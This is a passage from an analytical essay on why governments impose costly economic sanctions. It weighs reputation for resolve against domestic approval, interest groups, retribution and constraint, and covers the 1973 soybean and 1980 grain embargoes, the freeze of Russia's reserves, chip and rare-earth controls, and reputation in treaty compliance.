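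Selective punishment also looks unjust, which matters because the sender usually needs other governments to join its sanctions, or at least not to replace the lost trade. Onstad observes that tormenting small actors marks China as a bully. Zhang reports that during the Scarborough dispute a senior Chinese official, Dai Bingguo, said China would not stand for being bullied, especially by "small countries like the Philippines". Most of China's neighbours are small too, and analysts in Beijing worried about pushing them towards Washington.

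A sender can weaken the complaint that it singles out the weak by announcing beforehand which acts it will punish and applying the same test to everyone. A small violator is then punished first only because it broke the rule first. But the announcement also commits the sender to punishing a major partner for the same act, and if it later backs down, its easy success against the small violator will become evidence against it.

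Making an example of a weak target can also turn out to be a heavy burden on the sender. In a 2019 article that Zhang cites, the political scientist Ahsan Butt emphasises how much American decision-makers wanted to establish resolve when they invaded Iraq in 2003. The war, which may have been partly a demonstration to others, kept American troops in Iraq for more than eight years.

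## Domestic audiences and other rival explanations

In January 1980 the United States sanctioned the Soviet Union for invading Afghanistan. It stopped selling grain to the Soviets, who were a large customer, although few officials in Washington expected this to make the Soviet army leave. The government may have accepted the loss to protect its reputation, but there are other possible explanations. Jimmy Carter faced an election that November, the public was angry, and many people thought the invasion deserved punishment whatever the result.

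Most sanctions that fit the reputational explanation also fit others. If another motive was enough on its own to prompt a sanction, the sanction does not show that the sender put much value on its reputation, and it probably did little to improve that reputation.

### Voters who like to see action

The political scientist Taehee Whang (2011), in *Playing to the Home Crowd*, asks why governments keep imposing sanctions that they expect to fail. He writes the leader's payoff from a sanction roughly as

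*P* × *B* − (1 − *P*) × *C* + *A* − *K*

Here *P* is the chance that the target gives in, *B* is the benefit if it does, and *C* is the loss if it doesn't. *K* is the loss from imposing the sanction, whether or not the target gives in. *A* is what the leader gains, regardless of success, from an audience that likes to see something done. A sanction with no chance of working is still worth imposing if *A* is at least as large as *C* + *K*.

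Whang then argues that *C* and *K* are usually close to zero, which leaves only *A*. Trade with the target is mostly worth far less than 1 per cent of the sender's GDP, and suspending aid costs the sender nothing. The public also shares the losses, while the leader gets the credit. Even a sanction on a major trading partner, which is expensive for the country, can therefore do the leader little harm. The $12 billion a year calculated earlier for China comes to about $46 for each of the roughly 260 million Americans in 1994, and many of them would never have connected the loss with foreign policy.

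Whang tested whether *A* exists by comparing American sanctions with presidents' monthly Gallup approval ratings over the 624 months from 1948 to 1999. Because popularity may also affect the decision to impose sanctions, he used a backward-looking model, in which presidents react to their past ratings, and a forward-looking model, in which they act on the ratings they expect. Imposing sanctions raised approval the following month by 1.2 percentage points in the first model and 3.3 points in the second.

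The smaller estimate is easier to believe because the larger one has a wide margin of error (roughly 1 to 5.5 points) and implies that sanctions help a president about as much as starting a more serious international crisis does. A gain of 1.2 points is small compared with the usual month-to-month changes in approval, which have a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Whang does not show how long the gain lasts, and he treats all sanctions alike, regardless of their cost to the United States.

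If presidents impose sanctions to win votes, they should impose more of them as elections approach. Whang found no sign of this in either model, although he measured only the months until the next presidential or midterm election, treating the two as equally important to a president. He did find weak evidence that presidents with low approval ratings used sanctions more. Liou, in a doctoral dissertation, finds that governments use sanctions as a diversion more often when they face mass nonviolent protest and opposition in the legislature. Leaders may therefore use sanctions to ease political trouble at home rather than to prepare for a particular election.

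Voters seem less enthusiastic about sanctions once they know the cost to their own country. Heinrich, Kobayashi and Peterson (2017), in *Sanction Consequences and Citizen Support*, asked people to judge proposed sanctions with different consequences. Respondents preferred sanctions that cost their own country less, hurt the target's leaders and won lasting changes in policy. This counts against Whang's assumption that the outcome hardly matters, although the survey told respondents the likely consequences and real voters may hear only the announcement.

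In *Enhancing Public Support for International Sanctions*, Kantorowicz and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko ran experiments in Poland and Germany about the sanctions on Russia. Support depended on the coalition behind the sanctions and on an accompanying aid programme, as well as on the economic cost. In experiments on American opinion, *Public support for economic sanctions* found less support for sanctions that caused the target's population a lot of pain. How much economic cost Americans would accept is still unclear. *US Public and Economic Coercion* (2026) is a published plan for an experiment on this question, but it had no results in February 2026.

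A leader who wants domestic approval should prefer a sanction that is easy to announce and whose effects shoppers at home will hardly notice. Domestic approval therefore becomes a weaker explanation for a sanction as its cost to the sender grows and becomes more visible, especially if the public does not expect the sanction to work.

Drezner (2003) raises a different objection in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*. A target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede before they begin, so most successful coercion should end at the threat stage. Scholars who look only at imposed sanctions will then underestimate how often coercion works and may be too quick to explain it by domestic politics. In Kleinberg's sample, a third of the threats did succeed before any sanctions began, which supports his argument. But the argument explains only why a government would threaten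 sanctions, not why it would impose them after the threat has failed, which is where a domestic motive would matter most.

### Who inside the country pays

Interest groups can affect whether a government imposes sanctions and which ones it chooses. According to Kustra (2022), in *Economic sanctions as deterrents and constraints*, the economists William Kaempfer and Anton Lowenberg argued in 1988 that sanctions benefit domestic industries that compete with imports from the target. Such an industry may support a sanction even if it does not care about the target's offence.

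Suppose a government can choose between two sanctions. An import ban would raise prices, so consumers would lose $5 billion and domestic producers would gain $3 billion. An export ban would lose exporters $2 billion, and nobody at home would gain. Both would cost the sender a net $2 billion, but producers would lobby for the import ban and the consumers against it are scattered, while an organised industry would oppose the export ban. Imposing the export ban is therefore much better evidence of resolve, because the government has to overcome that opposition. An onlooker that judged resolve by the national total would miss this difference.

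The same logic helps explain exemptions. Whang notes that businesses bearing a concentrated loss can organise against a sanction more effectively than the general public, and that members of Congress tend to be more sensitive to these businesses than presidents are. If a government exempts its best-organised exporters, a sanction that looks expensive in total may have done it little political harm.

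Some domestic groups have aims other than protection from imports. In other research, Kustra found that American presidents cater to diasporas on sanctions when these voters are an important bloc in swing states. He also cites work by Dursun Peksen and co-authors showing that news coverage of human rights abuses drives American sanctions policy. Either influence could lead a government to punish one offender and ignore another that did the same thing, for reasons that have little to do with reputation.

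### Condemnation and punishment

A government may also impose sanctions because it thinks doing nothing would be wrong. Using the sanctions on Rhodesia as his example, the sociologist Johan Galtung wrote in 1967 that when military action is impossible and inaction looks like complicity, "something has to be done to express morality". He thought sanctions could serve this purpose even if they failed to make the target comply.

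Nossal (1989), in *International Sanctions as International Punishment*, points out that Galtung had earlier used "expressive" to mean releasing the tension of a conflict. A government needs no audience to release tension, but it does need one if it wants everybody to know it disapproves. That audience may include the same foreign governments with which a sender would want to build a reputation. Condemnation tells them what the sender thinks of an act, and a modest loss may be enough to show that the sender is sincere. To show resolve, the sender has to convince them that it would accept a large enough loss to punish the act again.

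Nossal uses James Lindsay's 1986 list of motives, which distinguishes five aims: compliance, subversion of the target's government, deterrence, symbolism for an international audience, and symbolism for a domestic one. Nossal thinks the list leaves out punishing a wrong. Punishment can be meant to compel an offender to stop, or to deter the offender and others. It can also be retribution, which harms the offender for what it did and is not meant to change anyone's future behavior. Retribution therefore succeeds once the target suffers, even if the target refuses to change course.

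Retribution explains why governments impose sanctions that seem to fail, but perhaps too easily. Any sanction that hurts its target counts as successful retribution, so we can't tell from its success whether retribution was the motive. Nossal therefore looks at what American officials said about Afghanistan.

Nossal finds little sign that Carter's officials expected to compel a Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. They often spoke of deterring further Soviet expansion, but he finds nothing in senior officials' public statements about deterring states other than the Soviet Union from invading their neighbours. Carter had also reacted inconsistently to three other invasions in 1979, by Vietnam, China and Tanzania. If Nossal is right, a prominent and apparently reputational sanction was hardly aimed at onlookers.

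A statement that Nossal quotes makes this less certain. Donald McHenry, the American representative at the United Nations, told the Security Council that if the world seemed to condone the intervention, "no state will be safe against a larger and more powerful neighbor". Nossal reads it as a warning about the Soviet Union, but it could apply to any powerful state.

Most of Nossal's evidence for retribution consists of officials saying that the Soviet Union would have to pay a price. A government trying to deter would say this too, since deterrence also depends on punishment. Carter's State of the Union address on 23 January is more persuasive evidence. In it he threatened to use force to protect the Persian Gulf, which was a much stronger deterrent than the sanctions, but he still insisted that the Soviet Union "must pay a concrete price".

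Retribution is also not fully impartial. When a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, many Western leaders called it murder. When an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290, most people in the West called it a tragic accident, and no other country supported Iran's demand for sanctions. The circumstances differed, but governments seem more likely to see an act as a crime when an adversary commits it.

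### Sanctions that pay without a concession

Some sanctions benefit the sender even if the target never changes its mind, because they leave the target with less to spend on the offending policy. Kustra models a target that divides its income between this policy and other goods. If the target is building a nuclear weapon, for example, a sanction that makes fissile material more expensive leads it to do less of this work.

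Sanctions on other goods are riskier. A ruler who can no longer buy luxury cars for his supporters might spend the money on secret police, and a state that cannot import conventional weapons might put more into its nuclear programme. Kustra shows that the effect depends on whether the target treats the banned goods as substitutes for the policy the sender opposes or as complements to it. Senders are not known to check which of these applies.

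A sanction that constrains the target can be worth imposing for that reason alone. Suppose a foreign weapons programme does the sender $10 billion of harm a year, and a sanction costing $2 billion a year makes the programme, and the harm it does, 30 per cent smaller. The sender is $1 billion better off every year, so it would keep the sanction for decades even if the target never gave in. If the sanction cost $4 billion a year, the sender would lose $1 billion a year, and the reputational benefit would have to cover only that $1 billion.

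The constraint also explains why sanctions can be long and costly, which is difficult to explain with models of deterrence. If both governments know everything about each other, a sanction meant to deter should never happen, because the sender would threaten it only when the target was going to obey. Miscalculation can explain a short sanction, but after a year or two each side should have learned what the other will bear. In Kustra's model, long and costly sanctions can occur without miscalculation, when the target values the policy too much, or the future too little, for any available threat to stop it.

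A sender that wants to constrain the target also has no reason to warn it, since a warning would give the target time to carry on or stock up. Kustra notes that just over a third of the 1,412 cases in the updated TIES data began without a threat. He gives the American sanctions on al-Qaeda as an example, because economic penalties were unlikely to deter people who were willing to die.

Some of the sanctions in that third may not be meant to constrain. The data probably miss many private threats, and a government that wants to condemn or punish doesn't have to warn the target either. Wanting to constrain a state is also no reason to sanction it once it has done what it set out to do, unless it will need more of the same supplies.

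*Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, offers another reason to impose sanctions under full information. In its model, two governments meet twice to divide part of the target's output. Before each meeting, both decide how much to spend on economic security, such as finding new suppliers or building a monopoly they could use as a weapon. They then either settle or fight an economic war, which destroys some output.

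In the model, two governments may fail to settle at their first meeting, but they always settle at the second, because sanctions would only waste what they are dividing. The model assumes that winning an economic war makes a government more resolved, meaning more willing to bear the cost of the next one. The governments spend most on economic security when they are fairly evenly matched, so both can end up spending less after one clearly wins.

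Suppose each government has 100 to spend. If they settle at the first meeting and stay evenly matched, each later spends 20 on economic security, which leaves 160 between them. If an economic war produces a clear winner, each later spends only 10, which leaves 180. Without discounting, the war makes the two better off in total if it destroys less than 20. They cannot get the same benefit by agreement, because neither can commit to spending less later.

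This model comes close to a reputational explanation, but it has no onlookers, and the sanction changes how resolved the governments are rather than what others believe about them. The model also assumes this change instead of explaining it. It is less favourable to expensive sanctions, since it predicts that governments become less likely to choose economic war as the damage from it rises.

### What each motive predicts

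The motives differ most in what they imply a government will do after announcing sanctions. The predictions in this table follow from the reasoning behind each motive, and researchers have tested only a few.

| Motive | Publicity | Sender cost accepted | Persistence after failure | Timing around elections | Choice of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation for resolve | High among possible violators | Up to the value of later deterrence | Long, because lifting it may look like backing down | No link | A violator that others see as similar to themselves |
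| Approval from voters | High at home | Low, or hard for voters to notice | Until attention moves on or prices rise | More before elections or when approval is low | Unpopular and in the news |
| Interest groups | Unnecessary | High for the public, low for organised groups | As long as the group benefits | More when the group's votes matter | A competitor of a domestic industry, or a government that a diaspora opposes |
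| Condemnation | High | Enough to look sincere | Short, unless lifting it would seem to condone the act | No link | Whoever committed the offence |
| Retribution | Some, because punishment includes public blame | Enough to make the target suffer | Until the target has suffered enough | No link | The offender, even if it will never offend again |
| Constraint | Unnecessary, and warning may do harm | Less than the harm prevented | As long as it reduces the harm | No link | A state that needs imports for the policy |

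Publicity does little to show whether a sender imposed a sanction to protect its reputation, to condemn the target or to win votes. The harm to the sender is more useful evidence. A sanction that hurts well-organised domestic groups, raises prices noticeably and does little to limit the target is hard to explain by votes, lobbying or constraint. Retribution could still explain it, and separating that motive from reputation would require knowing whether the sender acted differently when there was nobody left to deter.

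The choice of target can help identify the sender's motive. China's preference for conspicuous offenders that it can punish with little harm to itself looks more like concern for reputation than even-handed retribution. The Afghan sanctions are harder to classify, because an official with almost any motive in the table except constraint could have supported them. They were public, they came in an election year, and Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, said the administration did not intend to set a date for ending them.

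### Senders that expect more conflict

Researchers can also look for a reputational motive by asking which governments accept costly sanctions. In Drezner's 1998 statistical tests, senders that expected frequent conflict with the target started costlier coercion and gained smaller concessions, which supported both parts of his sanctions paradox.

This evidence is useful because it concerns the sender's decision rather than the target's reply. If governments ignored the future, the prospect of later disputes should not make them accept a larger loss now. The evidence also counts against a purely domestic explanation, which gives no obvious reason why expected conflict would matter.

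But a government that expects conflict with a rival should care about *relative gains* as well as its reputation, meaning whether a dispute leaves it stronger or weaker compared with that rival. Suppose a sanction costs the sender $2 billion and the target $5 billion. The sender is poorer, but it has gained $3 billion relative to its rival, which may matter if they will be competing for years. A government could want this result even if no other state ever heard of the sanction.

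Drezner had no direct measure of either concern. In *A model of economic coercion*, a chapter of his 1999 book, he uses alignment to measure expected conflict and assumes that expected conflict increases both concerns. Comparing adversaries with allies therefore cannot show which concern led the sender to accept the cost. Adversaries also differ from allies in that voters dislike them more, their offences look worse, and the sender gains more by limiting their power.

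A better test would look at sanctions that hurt the sender more than the target, because a concern for reputation could justify them but a concern for relative gains could not. The test would also count the other states likely to commit the same violation. Drezner's measure concerns future disputes between the same two governments, so even if reputation explains his whole result, it could be the sender's reputation with that one target rather than the general reputation needed to deter other states.

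### When the motives reinforce each other

Governments can usually have more than one motive for imposing sanctions, and each additional benefit reduces the reputational benefit needed to justify the cost. In the earlier calculation for China, sanctions costing $12 billion broke even only if an average violation did $60 billion of harm. If the sanctions had also prevented $6 billion of harm by constraining the target, they would have broken even at $30 billion of harm per violation.

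Motives other than reputation make a sanction easier to justify at home but usually make it weaker evidence of resolve. How much weaker depends on which motive onlookers suspect and whether that motive would apply to their own case.

In Kreps and Wilson's model, a tough sender can prefer punishing for any reason, such as pressure from voters, a protectionist lobby, anger at a wrong or the benefit of constraining the target. But the reason affects which other countries should worry. A lobby for domestic shoemakers should worry only countries that export shoes. A sender that gains by cutting off fissile material mainly threatens states that have to import it. If a government is known to punish invasions out of anger, any state planning an invasion has reason to worry.

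Retribution therefore supports a general reputation better than most of the other motives. A government that will punish a wrong at a loss to itself, without considering what it gains, does not need to bluff. Less resolved governments have a reason to imitate it, so Carter's talk of punishing the Soviet Union would have made sense from either kind of government.

Voters can also strengthen the sender's reputation if other states expect them to demand the same response next time. Whang allows that the audience benefit in his equation may include a foreign audience, with other states deterred from similar behaviour. But voters who welcome a sanction at first may not keep supporting it. If a leader imposes a popular sanction and lifts it when prices rise, other states see the retreat, and the country may end up with a worse reputation than if it had made no threat.

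## The cost of being seen as an unreliable economic partner

A government that gives up trade to punish one partner shows the others that it might cut them off too. Many of them will never break the rule it is enforcing, but they may still want to depend on it less. The sender then loses business, and its later sanctions do less damage.

### How partners protect themselves

Suppose a country buys most of its fertiliser from the sender, and an interruption would cost it $10 billion. A second supplier would prevent that loss but add $300 million a year to its bills. If the country sees a 2 per cent chance of an interruption each year, its expected annual loss is $200 million and it stays with the sender. If watching the sender impose a sanction raises its estimate to 5 per cent, the expected loss is $500 million and the second supplier is worth paying for. The same calculation applies to stockpiling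 and to developing a substitute at home.

These precautions can cancel a gain in credibility. In the earlier example, a sanction would make the onlooker lose 100, and seeing another violator punished doubled the onlooker's expected loss from 20 to 40. If the onlooker then finds other customers and suppliers, so that it would lose only 50, its expected loss falls back to 20. New suppliers take years to develop, though, so a sender that expects to be tested again soon may still benefit from punishing the violator. The states that most want to break the rule also have the strongest reason to take these precautions.

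Lost business also adds to the sender cost. In the earlier calculation for China, sanctions costing $12 billion broke even at $60 billion of harm per violation. If distrust cost the United States another $2 billion a year for ten years, the total cost would rise to $32 billion and the break-even harm to $160 billion per violation.

### The soybean embargo of 1973

The best-known example of lost trust is President Nixon's halt to American soybean exports in June 1973, which was an attempt to control inflation rather than a sanction. A poor anchovy catch off Peru had left livestock farmers short of protein feed, and soybean prices had jumped. According to *Trade Conflicts and Long-Term Consequences* (Colussi, Coppess and colleagues, 2025), American farmers grew about 70 per cent of the world's soybeans, and Japan relied on them for 90 per cent of its needs. The administration cancelled contracts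 without consulting Tokyo, then reinstated them by 1 October, once it was clear that the American crop was larger than expected.

Japan had done nothing wrong, so nobody could take the embargo as a sign of resolve, and any later harm to the sender came only from being seen as unreliable. That harm was probably greater than it would be after a sanction on a known offender, because Japan could not have avoided the embargo by behaving differently.

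In 1974 Japan set up an aid agency, JICA, which invested in soybean farming in the Cerrado, a Brazilian savanna whose soil had seemed too poor for large-scale agriculture. The joint programme with Brazil ran for about twenty years and cost the two governments billions of dollars. Brazil's soybean area grew from 19 million acres in 1977 to 117 million in the 2024–25 season, while the American area grew from 58 million to 86 million. By 2000, according to JICA, soybeans and soybean products earned Brazil $4.1 billion, a quarter of its agricultural exports. Brazil overtook the United States as a soybean exporter in 2013.

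The embargo probably caused only a modest part of this. Colussi and colleagues say the Japanese programme had little effect on production in the 1970s. The Agricultural Policy Analysis Center's *Japan's 21-year aid program helped put Brazil on the soybean map* lists the embargo fifth among several causes. Much of the early growth was in Brazil's temperate south, where soybeans replaced other crops. Expansion further north depended on varieties that Embrapa, the national research agency, bred for the tropics. Japanese money may have sped up a change that Brazil's land and research would have brought about anyway.

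Even so, the United States felt the consequences 45 years later. When China imposed a 25 per cent tariff on American soybeans in 2018, it could buy from Brazil instead, and Brazil's share of the Chinese market reached 82 per cent that year. Brazil's soybean exports rose by almost 40 per cent between 2017 and 2024, while American exports stayed at around 2 billion bushels.

### The grain embargo of 1980

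After Jimmy Carter embargoed grain sales to the Soviet Union, the Soviets quickly found other sellers. The CIA's *USSR*, an assessment of the embargo's first year, found that they replaced half of the 17 million tons the United States had denied them, so their total grain imports were 28 million tons instead of 36 million. Argentina refused to cooperate with the embargo, and the other exporters sold more than Washington had expected.

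Argentina gained most visibly. Its wheat exports to the Soviet Union rose by 2,000 per cent to nearly 2.5 million tons in one harvest, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Grain deal helps Soviets edge out US as Argentina's top trade partner*. In 1980 the two countries also signed an agreement for the Soviet Union to buy 22.5 million tons of other crops, including corn and sorghum.

At first, American farmers mostly found other buyers too. farmdoc daily's *U.S. Corn, Soybean, Wheat Exports and USSR Grain Embargo* shows that total American wheat exports were 25 per cent higher in 1979–80 than in 1977–78. They peaked at 48 million tonnes in 1981, the year Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo, and have never come close to that level since. By 1983–84, the American share of world wheat, corn and soybean exports was lower than before the embargo.

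The decline in wheat continued for decades. Baking Business' *Considering the enduring legacy of an ill considered grain embargo* (2025) puts the American share of world wheat trade at 40 per cent in the embargo year, 26 per cent in 1990–91 and 11 per cent in 2024–25. But that trade more than doubled over the period. If the United States still exported the 37.4 million tonnes it sold in the embargo year, its share would be 17 per cent. So most of the fall came from growth in other countries' exports, although some of that growth may have replaced American sales.

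In 1986 the US Department of Agriculture attributed most of the lost exports to a stronger dollar and slower world growth. The US government had also raised its support prices for corn and wheat after the embargo, which encouraged foreign competitors to expand. If it raised them to compensate farmers, part of the lost exports was an indirect cost of the embargo.

farmdoc daily suspects that the Department of Agriculture underestimated the long-run damage, because exports of corn and wheat never really recovered even after the dollar fell and farm policy changed. It also points out that the 1980 embargo was the fourth American embargo or suspension of farm exports in seven years, so importers may have been reacting to all four together. If distrust was the main cause, the countries that depended most on American grain should have moved away fastest. National totals cannot show whether they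 did.

### Russia's frozen reserves

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Other central banks learned that they might lose access to their emergency reserves when they needed them. Many commentators expected them to move out of dollars.

The dollar's share of reserves has fallen, but it was falling already. ActionForex's *IMF* gives it as 62.48 per cent in early 2018. It was about 59 per cent at the end of 2021, just before the freeze, and Berliner Zeitung's *Dedollarisierung ohne Ausverkauf* reports 56.70 per cent for June 2026. The share therefore fell by about three and a half points in the four years before the freeze and by a little over two in the four and a half years after it. (The IMF has since changed how it compiles these figures, so the comparison is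 approximate.)

Even this exaggerates how far central banks have moved away from the dollar. The IMF reports reserves in dollars, so a weaker dollar raises the reported value of reserves held in other currencies and lowers the dollar's share, even if central banks sell no dollars. *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz, 2025) found that exchange rates explained nearly all of the fall in the dollar's share in the second quarter of 2025.

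In the second quarter of 2026, by contrast, central banks bought other currencies, mainly euros. Their euro holdings rose by nearly $100 billion, while their dollar holdings stayed at about $7.5 trillion. But the EU joined the first freeze and held most of the frozen money, so a central bank afraid of another freeze would have no obvious reason to swap dollars for euros.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) argues that analysts pay too much attention to these percentages. The stock of dollar reserves has hardly changed in ten years, and governments now hold many of their dollars through state banks and pension funds, where the reserve figures don't count them. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *De-dollarisation* calls the fall in the dollar's share since 2015 marginal. That is too dismissive, but the paper also notes that foreigners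 held a record $9.2 trillion of American government bonds at the end of 2025.

Gold purchases are better evidence of fear, because no foreign government can freeze gold that a country keeps at home. The World Gold Council, an industry body, estimates that central banks bought roughly 500 tonnes a year in the decade before the freeze and more than 1,000 tonnes in each year from 2022 to 2024. They bought 848 tonnes in 2025, and the council expects them to buy at least as much in 2026, according to 财联社's *全球央行，扫货黄金* (2026), a Chinese news report.

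The timing is consistent with central banks buying gold because of the freeze, but they had other reasons too. Ryan (2026), in *Central banks worldwide buy gold at fastest pace since 2024*, reports that they bought 321 tonnes in the third quarter of 2026. A strategist at the World Gold Council thought that lower prices had encouraged some of them, and that others might expect the dollar to weaken. The largest buyers to disclose their purchases were China, with 63 tonnes, and Poland, with 41. China has reason to worry about Western sanctions, but Poland has less, as a member of the EU and NATO. Almost two-thirds of the buying was by institutions that did not disclose it, so outsiders cannot compare the motives behind most of the purchases.

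If the freeze caused all of the increase in central banks' gold purchases over the earlier average, it accounted for about 350 tonnes in 2025. At that year's price of roughly $110 million a tonne, those purchases were worth around $40 billion, or half of one per cent of the world's dollar reserves. The sender's loss would be smaller still, because it consists of slightly higher borrowing costs and some lost leverage. The freeze seems to have made central banks want more gold, but not to have created an alternative to the dollar for most of their reserves.

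### Chips and rare earths

American controls on chips have provoked a much more determined search for substitutes. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, and in 2024 Beijing put about $47 billion into a new state fund for the industry. Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip designer Nvidia, said in 2025 that his company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. (He opposed the controls, and Beijing had by then discouraged purchases too.)

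China had wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It created its first large state fund for chips in 2014 and set self-sufficiency targets in 2015. The controls probably had more effect on Chinese customers, who had preferred Nvidia's products and now had to buy from domestic suppliers, which helped those suppliers improve. Washington was mainly trying to constrain China rather than to impress onlookers, and it may consider the lost sales worthwhile if Chinese chips remain well behind. But each improvement in those chips weakens any later threat to withhold American ones.

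China was the sender when its rare earth exports to Japan stopped for about two months in 2010, during a dispute over a Chinese fishing captain whom Japan had detained. Japan then financed Lynas, an Australian mining company, and over the following decade reduced China's share of its rare earth supply from about 90 to about 60 per cent. Other countries did much less to reduce their dependence. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, and some foreign carmakers had to stop production.

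China agreed in June 2025 to speed up the licences. A month later the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Relaxing the controls did not persuade Washington that it could rely on China again. Yet China had kept its leverage through 15 years of warning, because its refineries processed rare earths cheaply and were hard to replace. A sender that dominates a market like this can damage its reputation for reliability for a long time before this weakens its threats.

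### When compliance offers no protection

Distrust can weaken a threat even if the target never finds another supplier. A state deciding whether to break a rule compares the chance of punishment if it violates, *q*, with the chance of punishment if it complies, *u*. With *s* as its loss from the sanction and *v* as the value of the violation, it holds back only if

(*q* − *u*) × *s* > *v*

The simpler version at the start assumed that *u* was zero, meaning that compliance was perfectly safe. Under that assumption, if *s* is 100 and *q* is 0.4, the threat deters any state that values the violation at less than 40. If the sender becomes more aggressive, so that *q* rises to 0.5 and *u* to 0.2, it is more likely to punish violations, but its threat deters only states that value the violation at less than 30.

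A sender needs to give assurance as well as make a credible threat. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) treats assurance as a commitment problem, since the sender has to convince its target that the threat depends on what the target does. Cebul and colleagues give the example of the Korean War. When American forces crossed the 38th parallel in October 1950, Mao Zedong concluded that war with the United States was coming whatever he did, and he dismissed later American promises of restraint. American sanctions that stay in place after a state has limited its nuclear programme also give targets reason to doubt that the threat depends on what they do.

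Cebul and colleagues tested the idea in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. They read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu, or Senkaku, islands, which Japan administers. China threatened "active measures" if the United States refused and promised peaceful relations if it agreed. Participants then advised on how to respond.

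The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept to an earlier deal with Vietnam over the Paracel Islands or pressed Vietnam for more. The table shows the average effect of each, with the standard error in brackets.

| What participants judged | China is militarily superior | China kept its deal with Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
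| Will China carry out its threat if refused? (five-point scale) | +0.40 (0.06) | No clear effect (0.07) |
| Will China leave American forces alone if the United States complies? (five-point scale) | −0.18 (0.08) | +0.34 (0.08) |
| How firmly should the United States resist? (four-point scale) | −0.18 (0.07) | −0.29 (0.07) |

Power made China's threat more believable and its promise less so, as the theory predicts. But the effect on the threat was about twice as large, so a stronger China still met less resistance overall. The experiment therefore shows that distrust offsets some of what power gains, not that tougher senders deter less. Cebul and colleagues think distrust could outweigh the gain for a sender whose threats people already believe, but their participants were on average unsure whether China would follow through.

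A record of restraint reduced willingness to resist by about 13 per cent and did not make the threat less believable. If this carries over to sanctions, a sender can look both firm and trustworthy. However, participants' confidence in China's promise rose only from 1.72 to 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, barely past the midpoint.

The experiment concerned a military threat over territory, and the participants were ordinary citizens of the target. It varied how China had treated a state that complied, whereas a costly sanction shows how a sender treats a state that did not. The experiment did not test whether onlookers who see a harsh but deserved punishment become more afraid of an undeserved one.

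### Sanctions tied to a published rule

Supporters of costly sanctions can reply that partners fear arbitrary punishment, and that a sender can avoid causing this fear by publishing the rule in advance, punishing only those who break it and lifting the sanction when they comply. In the terms used above, *q* is then high and *u* stays near zero, so a state that intends to obey has no reason to look for other suppliers.

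The experiment supports the part about keeping promises to those who comply. The two farm embargoes also fit the reply. In 1973 Japan had broken no rule and had no warning, and it responded by investing in a competitor for two decades. In 1980 the United States punished an invasion and honoured its existing grain commitments, and its worldwide exports hardly suffered at first. But Japan also depended far more on American soybeans than most customers did on American grain, so the difference may have had little to do with rules. The 1980 embargo also followed only half of the formula, since Reagan lifted it while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

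The reserve freeze is a harder test because, although Russia had plainly violated the ban on invading other countries, nobody had published a rule that an invader would lose access to its reserves. Most central banks kept their dollars, as one would expect if they thought the penalty applied only to extreme conduct. But central banks also bought more gold, which suggests that some were less sure. Many of the buyers are anonymous, so we cannot tell whether the worried ones were mostly governments that might one day commit a similar violation. If they were, the freeze may have frightened the governments that it should.

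China could not get the chip controls lifted by complying with any demand. A target in that position should look for substitutes as fast as it can, and China did. A sender whose real aim is to constrain its target cannot honestly promise to stop, so it cannot use this reply.

Publishing a rule also does little good if the sender decides for itself whether others have obeyed. Clinton's 1993 order was public, but its main test was vague and an American official would apply it. A government facing such a test can reasonably fear that the standard will change. A narrow rule with an outside judge would be more reassuring, though the sender would have to accept rulings it disliked, including one that cleared a rival.

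Lifting a sanction once the target complies also requires that the target still be able to comply. If the violation cannot be undone, the sender has to choose another condition, such as compensation or a period of good behaviour, and announce it early enough for others to believe it. A sanction with no end gives the target a strong reason to replace the sender permanently, and other partners can then buy from the suppliers the target develops.

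## Reputation and compliance with treaties

A state that breaks a treaty also breaks a promise, and its reputation may suffer even if nobody sanctions it. The more the violator loses this way, the less a sanction that hurts its sender has to add.

Writers on treaties often use the word "reputation" for three different things. Suppose a country secretly builds a weapon that a treaty bans, and one large member cuts off trade with it at a heavy loss to itself. Other governments may doubt the violator's promises. They may also expect the large member to punish the next violator, which is that member's reputation for resolve. And they may expect that some government will punish breaches of this treaty, even if it is not the same one each time.

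The violator has a reputation for keeping its word, the enforcer has one for punishing, and the treaty has one for being enforced. These can change separately. If the large member had ignored the violation, other governments would have trusted the violator just as little, but they would have taken the treaty less seriously. If the large member had punished the violator and then left the treaty, other governments might still have feared it in other disputes but broken the treaty without worrying about punishment. The political scientist Robert Keohane came close to this distinction in 1984, when he wrote that governments follow international rules for the sake of their reputation, from fear of retaliation, and because of "concerns about the effects of precedents" (quoted in Downs and Jones 2002, *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*).

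### What a violator loses

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman has done the most to develop the view that states comply with treaties to protect their own reputations. In *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2008), he argues that a reputation for compliance is valuable because it lets states make promises that others believe. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* (Blandford 2011) describes Guzman's 2002 model, in which a state offers its reputation as a kind of collateral. If the state breaks an agreement, potential partners offer it less in later agreements or refuse to deal with it. They lose nothing by lowering their opinion of it, so this penalty can work even when no state wants to impose a sanction that hurts itself. But Guzman did not expect it to work everywhere, and in 2002 he thought international law was unlikely to affect arms agreements or the laws of war.

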